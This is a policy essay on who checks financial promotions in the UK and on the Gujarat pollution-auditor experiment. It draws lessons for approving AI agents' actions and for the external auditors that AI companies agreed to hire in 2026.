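Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it has too little money to pay, and the threat of liability does little to make such a firm careful. Equity for Growth earned £1.14 in approval fees for every £1,000 that investors put in. It kept the fees if the bonds did well, and could lose no more than it had if they failed.

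If the law had instead required it to insure the whole £15.3 million, and insurers had expected 5% of the money to be lost, the premiums would have been at least £766,000. That is £109,000 for each memorandum that it approved for £2,500. Few small companies would have paid that, and some bonds would never have gone on sale, which may have been the right result. For AI agents, the approver's capital or insurance should depend on how much money the agents can move, because the approver's own revenue is a poor guide to the harm it can let through.

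Since 2020 the FCA has banned the marketing of speculative minibonds to ordinary retail investors. The ban exempts wealthy people and those who certify themselves as sophisticated investors (Mondaq, *Minibonds*, 2026). It would probably not have stopped Equity for Growth's memoranda, which already targeted those groups. In August 2026 the FCA was still warning people about sellers who ask them to tick a box confirming that they are sophisticated investors.

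### A small lender approves promotions for Binance

Unlike Equity for Growth, whose own field was corporate finance, rebuildingsociety.com took on approvals well outside its field. It ran a peer-to-peer platform where individuals lent money to businesses, and in August 2023 it announced it would approve promotions for crypto firms. Within six weeks it became the approver for Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange.

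Binance needed an approver because the UK extended section 21 to cryptoassets on 8 October 2023, and the rule covered overseas exchanges. Few approvers were available, as the trade body CryptoUK (2022) had warned, because no firm held FCA authorisation solely for being a crypto business. Crypto companies registered with the FCA under money-laundering rules could not approve other firms' promotions (Wedlake Bell, *New UK cryptoasset marketing rules will have major implications*), which ruled out many of the businesses that knew most about the product.

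In a statement that appeared in Alternative Credit Investor's *Rebuildingsociety to offer promotions advice to cryptoasset firms* (2023), the lender said it was qualified because it had reviewed promotions for other businesses, knew the FCA's rules on high-risk investments, and had a sister company whose technical team was familiar with cryptoassets. Its knowledge of the rules was an advantage because the new crypto rules closely resembled those for peer-to-peer lending, including the risk warnings and a cooling-off period for first-time investors.

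But an approver can know which warnings a web page needs without being able to tell whether the rest of the page is true. If an exchange advertises a 5% return on customers' coins, for instance, the approver has to find out who pays the 5% and what happens if they cannot. The only crypto expertise the lender mentioned belonged to its sister company.

The job was also very large. *Binance suspends access to cryptocurrency exchange for new users in UK*, a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post, says Binance's communications with UK customers included all the text on its website and app. Equity for Growth had approved 36 promotions in 20 months and still let seven misleading memoranda through.

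Crowdfund Insider's *P2P Lender Rebuildingsociety Denied Approval for Crypto Promotion Service* (2023) reported that the FCA referred only to its general aim of protecting consumers, and that the lender insisted it had "gone above and beyond the requirements". The FCA did not publicly accuse the lender of lacking expertise, but a competence gap is a fairly safe inference from the lender's own account of its experience.

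### Why the FCA acted within days

Cyprus Mail's *UK financial regulator blocks company from approving Binance marketing* (2023) reports that Binance told the FCA about the arrangement on 2 October and announced it on Sunday 8 October, the day the new rules took effect. Two days later, the FCA banned rebuildingsociety.com from approving crypto promotions for unauthorised firms and gave it until 5pm the next day to withdraw its existing approvals. The FCA also refused the lender's request for more time to comply with the new rules.

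Binance stopped accepting new UK customers on 16 October and began looking for another approver. Existing customers kept their services but could no longer receive promotions for further investment. The FCA said they should still get the messages they needed to withdraw, transfer or sell their holdings. *Ex-Binance Partner To Fight FCA's Crypto Role Restriction* (Davidson, 2023) reports that rebuildingsociety.com planned to refer the ban to the Upper Tribunal, which can consider an FCA decision afresh.

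The FCA moved this quickly using an existing power, section 55L of the 2000 Act, which lets it restrict a firm at once to protect consumers, without first proving that the firm broke a rule. It also used section 55L to stop Equity for Growth's regulated business in October 2024. Yet Equity for Growth's approvals stood for up to 18 months before the firm withdrew them, while rebuildingsociety.com's lasted a few days.

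The main difference was probably how much the FCA already knew about Binance. The FCA's *First Supervisory Notice* (2021) had barred Binance's UK company from regulated business without the regulator's consent and called Binance "not capable" of being effectively regulated. Binance gave up its UK permissions earlier in 2023, according to Forkast's *Binance halts new user registration in the U.K*, and returned a few months later with a small lender's approval. The FCA was also watching crypto promotions unusually closely that week. It added 146 firms to its warning list on the first day of the new rules, according to Qemali's *FCA shows it means business*.

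Equity for Growth attracted much less attention. It did not have to notify the FCA each time it approved a promotion, and dozens of introducers sold the bonds. In March 2018, while registering a new appointed representative, it did tell the FCA that the representative was introducing investors to a minibond company. The investigation began about a year later.

Acting early has drawbacks. The FCA published very little reasoning, and the lender lost a line of business in a day without any public finding that it had approved something misleading. Outsiders cannot easily judge the decision, because any losses it prevented cannot be counted. But the FCA can lift a mistaken ban, whereas it had no way to recover the commission for Asset Life's investors.

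An approver also gives the regulator a UK firm it can act against. The FCA put Huobi, an overseas exchange now called HTX, on its warning list in October 2023. Freeths' *Crypto promotions under fire* describes how the FCA later took the exchange to the High Court over its promotions. HTX eventually left the UK, and lawyers in Law360's *Binance and HTX Signal Regulatory Enforcement Priorities* took the case as evidence that cross-border enforcement is limited. With Binance, the FCA only had to give an order to a UK lender, although this worked because Binance chose to comply.

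Suspending an approver affects all its clients at once. Binance, for example, had to stop taking new customers. Suspending an approver of AI agents could interrupt an agent halfway through a pension transfer, when the money has left the old scheme but not yet reached the new one. The regulator would have to state which actions the agents could finish, much as the FCA made sure that Binance's customers could still withdraw their money.

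### Crypto firms will soon need their own licences

The UK is now replacing most crypto firms' approvers with licences. From 25 October 2027 a company that provides regulated crypto services in the UK will need FCA authorisation, and it will then be able to issue its own promotions. Applications opened on 30 September 2026. What happens to a firm that relies on an approver in the meantime depends on when it applies, according to the FCA's *Cryptoasset firms*:

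- A firm that applies by 28 February 2027 can keep using its approver until the FCA decides.
- A firm that applies later can keep its approver until 25 October 2027. If it is still waiting for a decision then, it can send promotions only in connection with contracts it already has.
- A firm that does not apply must wind down its UK crypto business before that date.

Morrison Foerster's *UK Crypto Regulation Gets Underway* (2026) warns that firms applying after February may not get permission in time and may have to stop regulated work until they do. The FCA has told approvers not to approve promotions for anyone who carries on a regulated activity without the required permission. An overseas exchange will no longer be able to serve UK customers by hiring an approver instead of getting a licence.

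The approver of an exchange's promotions checks what the exchange tells people, but the FCA can examine the business itself when it licenses an exchange. An exchange with honest promotions could still lose its customers' coins. An AI agent's approver would have a similar limitation if it saw each proposed payment but knew nothing about the security of the system that produced it.

An authorised firm can still approve promotions for an unlicensed company in its own corporate group without holding the approver permission, so a business can again be checking its own colleagues' work.

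Overseas crypto firms will have relied on approvers for about four years by the time the new regime starts. A regulator could likewise require approval for AI agents temporarily, while it works out how to license the companies that run them.

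## The UK's 2024 permission requirement for approvers and what it changed

Until February 2024, any firm with an FCA licence could approve promotions for unauthorised businesses, whatever the licence was for. For example, a mortgage broker could approve an advert for bonds in a wind farm. Equity for Growth and rebuildingsociety.com both worked under that rule. Approvers now need a separate permission, which they get through a process the FCA calls the gateway.

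The old rule treated any firm fit to hold a licence as fit to check other people's adverts. HM Treasury's *Regulatory Framework for Approval of Financial Promotions* (2021) gave three reasons for abandoning it. Approvers could work outside their field. Some accepted what clients told them without asking whether a client could pay the return it advertised. The FCA also had no complete list of the firms that approved promotions, because it only came across them during other work.

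Without a list of approvers, the FCA could not inspect them as a group or notice when an unlikely firm started approving promotions. In *Introducing a gateway for firms who approve financial promotions* (2023), the FCA wrote that it had historically had "very little oversight" of approvals and lacked the data to say how common the harm was.

### Permission for particular products

Under the new section 55NA of the Financial Services and Markets Act, an authorised firm may not approve another business's financial promotion unless the FCA has given it permission. The permission can cover all promotions or only some kinds, so a firm that knows property bonds need not get permission to approve crypto promotions. The FCA can refuse or cancel a permission if that would advance one of its objectives, such as protecting consumers.

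The Financial Conduct Authority can also cancel the permission of a firm that has neither approved nor refused a promotion for 12 months. A firm that refused every promotion submitted to it during that time would therefore not lose its permission for inactivity.

A firm that approves a promotion without permission risks a fine, a public censure or the suspension of its licence. The client that publishes the promotion commits a criminal offence, just as if nobody had approved it.

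Some firms asked the government to give existing approvers the permission automatically. HM Treasury refused because the FCA had never assessed whether those firms were competent approvers. Existing approvers had to apply between 6 November 2023 and 6 February 2024, and could continue approving until the FCA decided. That decision could take up to a year if the application was incomplete. Anything they approved in the meantime stayed valid even if the FCA rejected their application.

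### What an applicant has to show

Applying costs £5,000, the price of two approvals at Equity for Growth's average fee. Two of the firms that the FCA consulted suggested varying the charge with the applicant's size or the risk to consumers, but it kept a flat fee. Among other things, it asks applicants:

- which types of product they want to cover, and what experience their staff have of each;
- how they will establish that an investment is genuine and commercially viable;
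- how they will find out whether fees or commissions could stop it paying the advertised return;
- how many promotions they expect to approve, what they will charge, and what share of their revenue this will bring in;
- how they will withdraw an approval.

One respondent objected to the question about viability, arguing that judging whether a product could succeed was not an approver's job and that investors might take the approval as a recommendation. The FCA replied that an approver cannot tell whether an advertised return is misleading without working out whether the product could plausibly deliver it after fees. The FCA is surely right, since nobody could have judged Asset Life's 8.75% bond properly without knowing that the company needed to earn almost 14%.

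The FCA sets no maximum volume for a firm or an individual reviewer. The closest the gateway comes to a limit is the question about numbers, and applicants must have enough resources for the volume they plan. Workloads vary widely. One firm told the FCA it approved about 60 items a week, while Equity for Growth had averaged fewer than two a month.

Two respondents objected to giving details of individual employees, because the firm is responsible for an approval. The FCA kept the question, but it does not require firms to tell it when those employees are replaced. If a firm loses all its expertise in a product, it is supposed to stop approving promotions for that product and tell the FCA. A firm whose only crypto specialist resigns a month after it gets permission therefore has to report that it is no longer competent to approve crypto promotions, and give up the fees for approving them.

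### What approvers must report

The FCA first proposed that approvers notify it of every promotion within a week of approving it. More respondents opposed this than supported it, and five doubted that the FCA could read the notices as fast as they arrived. The FCA then narrowed the requirement to cryptoassets and to products that firms may not market to the general public, including minibonds. For these, the approver must send the FCA a copy of the promotion within seven days, with details such as the client's name, the size of the issue and the advertised return.

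Approvers of any product must also notify the FCA within seven days if they change or withdraw an approval because they are concerned that consumers could be harmed or that the client has deceived them. The FCA can ask a firm for more notices if it is worried about that firm's work.

All of these notices arrive after the approval, so a misleading advert may already have been circulating for a week. If the FCA would have struggled to read a notice for every promotion, it could not read one for every action of an AI agent that makes thousands of payments a day. It would need software to pick out the notices a person should read.

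Every six months, each approver also reports how many promotions it approved for each type of product, how many complaints it knows of, and both its revenue from approvals and its total revenue. It must file the report even if it approved nothing.

The FCA estimated that the notices and reports would cost the industry between £0.45 million and £4.68 million over ten years. It could not estimate the benefit, so it calculated the benefit needed to cover the cost, which was between 41p and £4.25 over the decade for each of 1.1 million investors. Preventing a fiftieth of the losses at London Capital & Finance (LCF) would cover even the upper cost estimate. The estimate leaves out costs that are harder to measure, such as higher approval fees and good businesses no longer being able to find an approver.

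### Investors still cannot easily claim against an approver

The government banned approval and let the FCA lift the ban for suitable firms, instead of making approval a regulated activity, the legal category for work such as giving investment advice. It chose the ban partly because that would disrupt the existing system less. The choice affects who bears the losses, because the Financial Ombudsman Service generally hears complaints only about regulated activities and work ancillary to them, and the industry's compensation scheme has a similar limit.

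The FCA decided not to extend the ombudsman's jurisdiction to approvals. It thought the change would add little protection and might give consumers unrealistic hopes of redress, and it wanted to keep a viable market of approvers. Of the 19 respondents on this point, 90% agreed. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advises the FCA on consumers' interests, strongly disagreed, arguing that people should have somewhere to take a valid complaint when an approver was partly to blame for their losses.

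The FCA's argument about the market has merit, because few approvers could afford full insurance against the losses they might cause. But approval stays cheap partly because investors bear the losses when it fails. The FCA said it would consider using its powers to get investors redress if there was significant harm and someone could show the approval had caused it. Unlike Equity for Growth's investors, people whose approver had no part in selling the product may be unable to go to the ombudsman.

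### Who got through the gateway

The FCA had expected between 47 and 100 applicants, but 107 firms applied in the first three months. According to a freedom of information response from the FCA, by autumn 2025 it had approved 75 of them and rejected one, 30 had withdrawn, and one was still waiting. Another 27 existing firms had applied since, and 17 had succeeded. The FCA had not cancelled any approver's permission.

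One rejection in 107 may understate how many applications would have failed. In an earlier response about applications for new licences, the FCA explained that most firms facing refusal withdraw first. Over 21 months in 2020 and 2021, it formally refused four applications, while applicants withdrew 811. At least half of those withdrawals were the firm's own decision, for example because it had changed its mind.

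If the same was true at the gateway, no more than 15 of the 30 firms withdrew under pressure from the FCA. With the one rejection included, the FCA would have turned away at most about 15% of the first applicants. The rejection is also ambiguous, because in the earlier response the FCA used "rejected" for applications that firms had filled in wrongly and that it sent back without assessing.

The comparison is rough, because existing approvers had clients to lose and may have tried harder to get permission than a new business would. The figures also don't show whether any of the 75 received a narrower permission than they asked for, which would be a partial refusal. Other firms may have stopped approving without ever applying. Their exit could be the reform's largest effect, but nobody can count them because nobody had a list of approvers before the reform.

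Some respondents had feared that too few approvers would remain. With 92 successful applications, a general shortage seems unlikely, though a client with an unusual product might still have very little choice.

### The FCA's review of ten approvers

The FCA published the results of a review of ten approvers on 27 May 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA review of financial promotion approvers finds some firms need to raise* (2026). The approvers' clients were in crowdfunding, corporate finance and "buy now, pay later" credit. The FCA wrote in its *Review of financial promotion approvers finds some firms need to raise standards* that it had sampled promotions approved since each firm was authorised. If that means since the firm got its original licence, not its approver permission, some of the promotions may predate the reform.

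The best firms considered customers' needs from the start of the process. Others approved adverts with unsubstantiated claims, and some relied on third-party templates instead of doing proper checks. Huisamen worked in a similar way at LCF, but these firms had either persuaded the FCA that their processes were adequate or were waiting for its decision.

Some approvers also let ordinary investors see promotions intended for professionals. An approver could check every sentence of such a promotion and still miss this problem, because it depends on who can open the web page. An AI agent's approver would face the same difficulty with an investment that suits one customer but not another.

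One firm had to carry out a remediation exercise, and some websites were blocked to retail customers. The FCA did not publish how many promotions it sampled or how many of the ten firms fell short, so the review shows that bad approvals still happened under the gateway, but not whether they were common.

In 2023, the FCA promised to review its approach within 24 months of the rules taking effect, which meant by February 2026. The May review does not appear to be the promised one. It came over three months after the deadline, and the FCA did not present it as that review. More importantly, it covered the work of ten firms, whereas the promised review was supposed to assess whether the regime itself was working, including whether the FCA was collecting the right data and whether the ombudsman should hear complaints about approvals. The May announcement addressed neither question.

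### The FCA's own measures of success

The FCA said in 2023 it would judge the gateway by admissions, supervisory action and enforcement over approvals, and the data approvers reported. None of these yet shows clearly whether the gateway is working.

The admission figures are hard to interpret because a high pass rate could mean either that applicants were good or that the test was easy.

The FCA's *Financial promotions data 2024* (2025) gives examples of supervision from the gateway's first year. One approver had a client that the FCA believed was illegally promoting investments to UK consumers. After the FCA intervened, the approver began requiring new clients to block UK visitors from their websites, apps and social media pages before it would take them on. The FCA also praised an approver that used software to detect changes to clients' web pages after approval. Such software could have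 detected when LCF's website reverted to an earlier version.

The FCA restricted 20 firms' ability to issue or approve promotions in 2024, 18 of them at their own request. It did not say how many of the 20 were approvers. A high number could mean either that approvers were doing badly or that the FCA was watching them more closely.

It is too early to judge the gateway by enforcement, because cases take years. The FCA had nine open investigations into approvals in 2023. Its censure of Equity for Growth came more than eight years after the first approval in the case. At that pace, a case about a promotion approved in the gateway's first month might not finish until 2032 or later.

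The complaints data may also be incomplete, because customers usually complain to the company that sold them the product and the approver may never hear about it. After the first returns came in, the FCA had to remind several approvers to ask their clients for complaints data. Its account of those returns doesn't give a total number of complaints.

### Why the yearly totals cannot settle it

The FCA publishes the number of promotions that authorised firms change or withdraw after it intervenes. It also counts its public alerts about unauthorised firms and individuals.

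| Year | Promotions changed or withdrawn | Alerts about unauthorised firms and individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 573 | 1,410 |
| 2022 | 8,582 | 1,882 |
| 2023 | 10,008 | 2,286 |
| 2024 | 19,766 | 2,240 |

The figure in the first column almost doubled in the gateway's first year, but it had risen fifteenfold between 2021 and 2022, before the gateway existed. It also includes firms' own adverts, which need no approver. In 2024, 46 licensed claims management companies, which help people seek compensation, accounted for 9,197 of the total. Their most common problems were in adverts about housing repairs and car finance.

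A single firm can also distort the total. Financial Institutions News reported that one firm withdrew more than twice as many promotions in the third quarter of 2024 as all firms had in the second. The second-quarter total was 3,273, so this firm accounted for about a third of the year's figure. Many of the promotions it withdrew were old ones, which it removed as a precaution.

The totals also depend on how much checking the FCA does, because more checks will find more bad adverts even if standards have not changed. In the second quarter of 2024, 69% of the promotions it reviewed came from its own monitoring, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA financial promotions interventions double*. The law firm Linklaters suspected, in *The FCA's really hitting its stride on financial promotions interventions*, that the regulator was doing more spot-checks and also getting large firms to withdraw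 promotions in bulk.

Comparing losses before and after 2024 would not work much better. Both minibond cases predate the FCA's ban on marketing minibonds to ordinary investors, which became permanent in January 2021. If fewer people lost money on approved minibond promotions after 2024 than in 2018, the ban could explain most of the fall. The Consumer Duty also began in July 2023, and by then Google and Meta were already refusing most financial adverts that a regulated firm had not issued or approved. According to the FCA's *New regime for securities and what consumers should look out for*, new rules on offering securities to the public, including minibonds, have applied since January 2026.

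A better test would be to draw a random sample of approved promotions every year and publish the share that broke the rules. The FCA can now identify which firms to sample from using the half-yearly reports, so it could start at any time. However, it cannot measure the error rate before 2024. A government planning to require approval for AI agents could avoid this problem by measuring, before the requirement begins, how often the agents' actions harm customers.

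### Would it have caught the two minibond cases?

The gateway would have made very little difference in the LCF case, because LCF needed no approver once it had its own licence and would need none today. Before that, Sentient Capital would have needed permission to approve LCF's promotions. The FCA would have asked about the people checking them, and might have noticed that one person was handling compliance for both companies. But the FCA would have had only a few months to act before LCF got its licence.

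The same gap remained after the reform. In October 2026 the FCA banned Jeffrey Dawkins, the former chief executive of Vector Wealth, and fined him almost £270,000. Professional Adviser's *FCA bans and fines ex-CEO after misconduct led to £4m losses* (2026) reports that he had acted as a front for a disqualified director who used the company to sell high-risk bonds. The FCA's *Warning Notice Statement* (2026) names nobody but appears to describe the same case. It concerns a small authorised firm that marketed and issued its own bonds. Investors took false confidence from the firm's licence and lost nearly £4.4 million. The alleged misconduct lasted until January 2025, almost a year after the gateway came into force.

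Equity for Growth is a better test, because it approved other companies' promotions and would have had to apply. The FCA would have asked how the firm checked whether commissions could stop an investment from paying its advertised return, which was the risk it failed to tell investors about. A firm with no answer might have been refused permission or withdrawn its application. But Equity for Growth had been in corporate finance for ten years and knew about the commissions, so it could probably have written a good answer and then ignored it.

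Equity for Growth's conflict of interest would have been harder to spot from the revenue figures the FCA asks for, which are revenue from approval fees and total revenue. The firm earned much larger sums from the same clients for other work. Those sums would have been counted only in the total, so the firm could have looked more independent of its clients than it was.

The seven-day notices would have given the FCA its best chance to stop the sales early, because it would have received each memorandum within a week, with the size of the issue and the promised return. Neither the notice nor the memorandum would have shown the commission, but a return of 18% over 18 months should have made someone ask how the company planned to earn it. If the FCA had asked in early 2018, it might have stopped the sales more than a year before it did. But more notices would not have helped if its staff had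 looked only at the wording, as they did with LCF.

### What escapes the gateway

A firm does not need the permission to approve its own promotions for others to publish, promotions by unlicensed companies in its corporate group, or promotions by its appointed representatives for business it has accepted responsibility for. HM Treasury reasoned that a firm should have the expertise to judge promotions for its own products. Firms may well have that expertise, but LCF's managers knew its bonds better than anyone, and this did not protect investors. Some respondents wanted to remove the exemption for corporate groups, but the government kept it because companies within a group work closely together.

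Other exemptions remove the need for an approver altogether, including those for investors who certify that they are wealthy or sophisticated. The FCA's August 2026 warning about self-certification, *Consumers warned to beware of risky mini-bonds and loan notes*, also described unregulated introducers who took large commissions out of people's investments, and companies that used trusts to try to stay outside the FCA's rules. Some sellers pointed to a regulated firm's administrative role to make an investment look safer, much as LCF had used its own licence.

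The FCA issued the warning after the failure of Woodville Consultants, which funded legal claims by selling loan notes to the public. Loan notes work in much the same way as minibonds. When it defaulted, Woodville owed investors more than £240 million (City AM, *Investors risk losing life savings with unregulated services, watchdog warns*), slightly more than LCF owed its bondholders. The FCA did not say which exemption, if any, Woodville had relied on. International Adviser's *FCA issues fresh warning over unregulated loan notes following firm failures* also describes the collapse of companies connected to Godwin Capital, whose loan notes led to a £155 million court freezing order.

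It is unclear whether the gateway pushed bad sellers towards the exemptions. A company that cannot find a willing approver has a reason to look for customers who will self-certify instead. But self-certification is much older than the gateway, and the FCA's alerts about unauthorised sellers fell slightly in 2024, after rising for years. The number of alerts also depends on how hard the FCA looks, so the fall does not rule out a shift to the exemptions. A large part of the harm happens where no approver is involved, so improving approvers cannot prevent it. The FCA has asked the government to review the exemptions.

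### Extending the model to principals

The Treasury now wants to require firms to get a similar permission before they take on appointed representatives. At present any authorised firm can become a representative's principal without further permission. The Treasury has concluded that this is a gap, because a firm can be capable of running its own business and still be poor at overseeing someone else's. About 2,400 principals have some 34,000 representatives between them, according to HM Treasury's *The Appointed Representatives Regime* (2026).

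One of the Treasury's exemptions from the approver gateway lets principals approve their representatives' promotions without permission. The Treasury justified this in 2021 by saying that the rules already required principals to have enough expertise to oversee those businesses. It now accepts that nobody specifically checks this expertise before a firm starts acting as a principal, which undermines the exemption.

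The proposal follows section 55NA in most respects. The FCA could grant permission on limited terms, and refuse or cancel it to protect consumers. But the 2,400 existing principals would receive the permission automatically, which the Treasury refused to allow for approvers. The Treasury wants to avoid disrupting the representatives' businesses, and assessing thousands of firms would take far more work than assessing 107. The drawback is that the FCA would start by assessing only new principals and would have to find any unsuitable existing ones through ordinary supervision.

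The Treasury's proposal would give customers more access to redress than the FCA did when it dealt with approvers. If a principal were not responsible for its representative's actions, customers could complain to the ombudsman about the representative itself. The consultation closed on 9 April 2026, according to HFW's *HM Treasury consults on reform of the Appointed Representatives regime*. The government has not yet set a timetable, and the changes to the permission need legislation.

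## An experiment on who pays the checker: pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at about half of 473 factories. The trial is close to a rerun of the Equity for Growth case with someone other than the clients paying the approver.

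The factory paid for the auditor's report, and a clean report helped to keep the regulator away. The same conflict produces approver capture, where an approver's judgement shifts in favour of whoever pays, chooses or employs it. The auditors were not approvers themselves, since a factory didn't need their consent to keep running.

### How factories bought a clean report

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce the pollution limits. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire an audit firm. The firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The regulator could close a factory that broke the limits or have its electricity cut off.

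On paper, the safeguards were quite strict. The regulator certified each four-person audit team every two years, and team members needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report.

The reports were unreliable anyway. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200. Factories that gave a figure had paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial, industry representatives then asked the court to reconsider the whole system,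 arguing partly that the regulator never followed up the audits, but the court kept it.

### Four changes to the rules

The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules consisted of three changes in 2009, with a fourth added in 2010.

**Random assignment.** Each factory was assigned an auditor at random and had to use that auditor. Auditors could no longer win more business by being lenient, and a factory could not replace an auditor who gave it a bad report.

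Auditors received a fixed fee of $900 for each audit, from a central pool of money the researchers had raised. The fee covered the cost of the measurements and left a small profit. The fixed amount also prevented auditors from charging more to factories that could not choose another auditor.

Engineering colleges, which did not compete for this work, re-checked a random fifth of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew how likely a re-check was but not when it would happen.

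In the second year, the researchers tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received $1,050 an audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

To judge the old system, the researchers also needed true readings from factories still under it. Towards the end of the second year, they sent the same colleges to a sample of those factories without warning the factories' auditors. The researchers did not pass the results to the regulator or use them to set anyone's pay.

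### What the auditors reported and what the colleges measured

The comparison covers eight pollutants in the last season of the trial. The shares are approximate:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Colleges' readings within the legal limit | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely passed about 29 readings in every 100. The new rules cut that by around 80%.

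Under the old rules, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for dust and soot from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor who was only trying to please the customer would have no reason to make a clean factory look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring. Some auditors were therefore rubber-stamping, including for some factories that would have passed an honest test.

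Auditors working under the new rules still reported 39% of their dust readings as just below the limit, while the colleges found only 14% in that range.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory under the new rules. This difference can't be explained by the new scheme's higher pay attracting better firms. It is also evidence against trying to solve approver capture by licensing only people of good character, because these firms' honesty depended on who had hired them and whether anyone would check.

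### Why only the dirtiest factories cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

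The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The factories that cut their pollution were the ones furthest over the limit, probably because the regulator was much more likely to act on accurate reports about them. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases. When they found pollution less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

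The researchers estimate the cost of the reform, including cleaner equipment, at about $1,300 a factory and the benefit at $7,300, but they call these numbers "far from definitive".

### What the trial cannot separate

The trial tested the four changes together, and 473 factories were too few to test each one separately. It therefore can't show how much a government would gain from central payment alone, for example.

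The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules fell through the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, though something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence that re-checks had an effect is weaker. Audit firms that had recently had a reading unexpectedly re-checked at a factory under the old rules then reported more accurately at other factories under those rules.

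Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another, which seems right. If factories can still choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency wins an auditor business, and re-checks have to outweigh that incentive. If an auditor gets a higher fee and nobody checks the work, the auditor can keep the extra money or share it with the factory. If auditors are assigned at random with no minimum fee, the one chosen might not be able to afford to take the measurements.

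The new rules also did nothing about factories that submitted no audit, about three in ten in each group. An approval scheme for AI agents would have the same gap if operators could avoid it as easily as minibond sellers avoid section 21.

In a parallel trial, the same researchers had the regulator double its inspections at a group of factories, and compliance rose only slightly. The extra visits were random, and the regulator found fewer extreme polluters on them than on the visits it chose itself. Random re-checks are the right way to measure how honest auditors are, but a regulator looking for the worst harm should also use what it already knows.

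Gujarat's regulator reformed its audit system in 2015 and now requires random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL is a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Duflo directs, so it has an interest in the scheme's success. In J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, Duflo welcomed the adoption of "key components" of the system, so the state may not have adopted all four. A permanent scheme also has to work for longer than the experiment's two years, and the researchers raised the possibility that re-checkers would eventually collude with auditors.

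### Re-checking an approval

A college can measure a factory's wastewater again ten days later and compare the result with the auditor's. An approval is harder to check this way. If an approver lets an AI agent transfer the £300,000 pension in the opening example, a second reviewer can check the file the next week to see whether the valuation was there and whether the agent got the fees right. But whether the woman should have given up a guaranteed income depends on how long she lives and how her investments do, which nobody will know for decades.

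Re-checks would therefore work best on the factual parts of an approval. For example, a re-checker with access to Equity for Growth's records could have found the commissions missing from its seven memoranda in an afternoon. On questions of judgement, two competent advisers may honestly disagree, so an approver whose pay depended on agreeing with the re-checker would have a reason to guess the re-checker's answer. Planted test cases with known answers, described below, avoid some of this difficulty.

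Re-checkers would also have to review refusals. Gujarat's factories all wanted low readings, so the auditors' dangerous errors were readings that were too low. But an approver who is paid a fixed fee and punished only for bad approvals can avoid punishment by refusing anything difficult, and some customers would miss transfers that were good for them.

For irreversible transfers, the second reviewer should see the sampled cases before the money moves. A re-check ten days later may make the approver more careful next time, but it doesn't help the customer whose pension has gone. With a sample of one in five, most customers would not have to wait.

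### The auditors that six AI companies have agreed to hire

On 29 September 2026 six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for the most advanced models. Each company is to have internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors that receives the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

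The companies have since agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Their minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so each company will have picked its auditor before it has to settle those standards. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

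This is close to Gujarat's old system, with fewer safeguards. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment, points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One of her examples is an evaluator reviewing controls it helped to design. Roughly the same thing happened when London Capital & Finance's outside approver used a process that Huisamen had designed.

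Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, published methods and independent review of their work. All of these would help, but none would stop the company from choosing and paying its own auditor. Gujarat already had minimum qualifications and rotation while its auditors were inventing readings. Independent review comes closest to what changed in the trial, provided the reviewers repeat some of the tests rather than just read the report.

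Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut on price by those who don't. Gujarat's $480 audits are an example of such undercutting.

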